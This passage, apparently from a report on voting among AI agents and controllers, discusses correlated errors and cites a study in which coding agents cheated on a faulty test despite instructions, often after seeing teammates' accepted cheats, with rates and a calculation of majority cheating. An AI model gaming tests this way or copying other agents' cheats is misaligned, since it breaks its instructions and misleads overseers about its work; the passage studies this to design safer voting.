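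The figures should not be applied to other kinds of controller. Five driving programs trained from different seeds share a reward and a network design instead of a large body of text, so together they could be worth more or less than two independent votes. The underlying problem of repeated errors is still relevant to them. At the hard steps of Checkers Jumping, a model repeated its wrong moves much as other models repeated their wrong judgements, and extra votes did not help in either case.

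### Keeping the votes secret

Agents can also make the same errors because they copy one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with coding agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed it or report the fault. The agents did not vote, but in many experiments they could read their teammates' work.

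When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw the system accept a teammate's cheat. Rejecting cheats only partly solved the problem. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The effect depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

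A rough calculation shows that such copying could make a majority of five agents cheat about 20 times as often. If each agent cheats 7% of the time, independently of the others, a majority cheats in about 0.3% of votes. In one experiment, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing a cheat with no label showing whether the system had accepted it. If the first agent votes openly and the other four copy a cheat at that rate, a majority cheats in about 6% of votes.

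Voters should therefore commit to their choices before they can read anyone else's, but they can still share some information. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat about the faulty test, the number of agents that cheated fell from 54 of 84 to 18. A voting system could circulate such warnings, for example about a sensor that seems to be stuck, and still keep every vote hidden until all are in.
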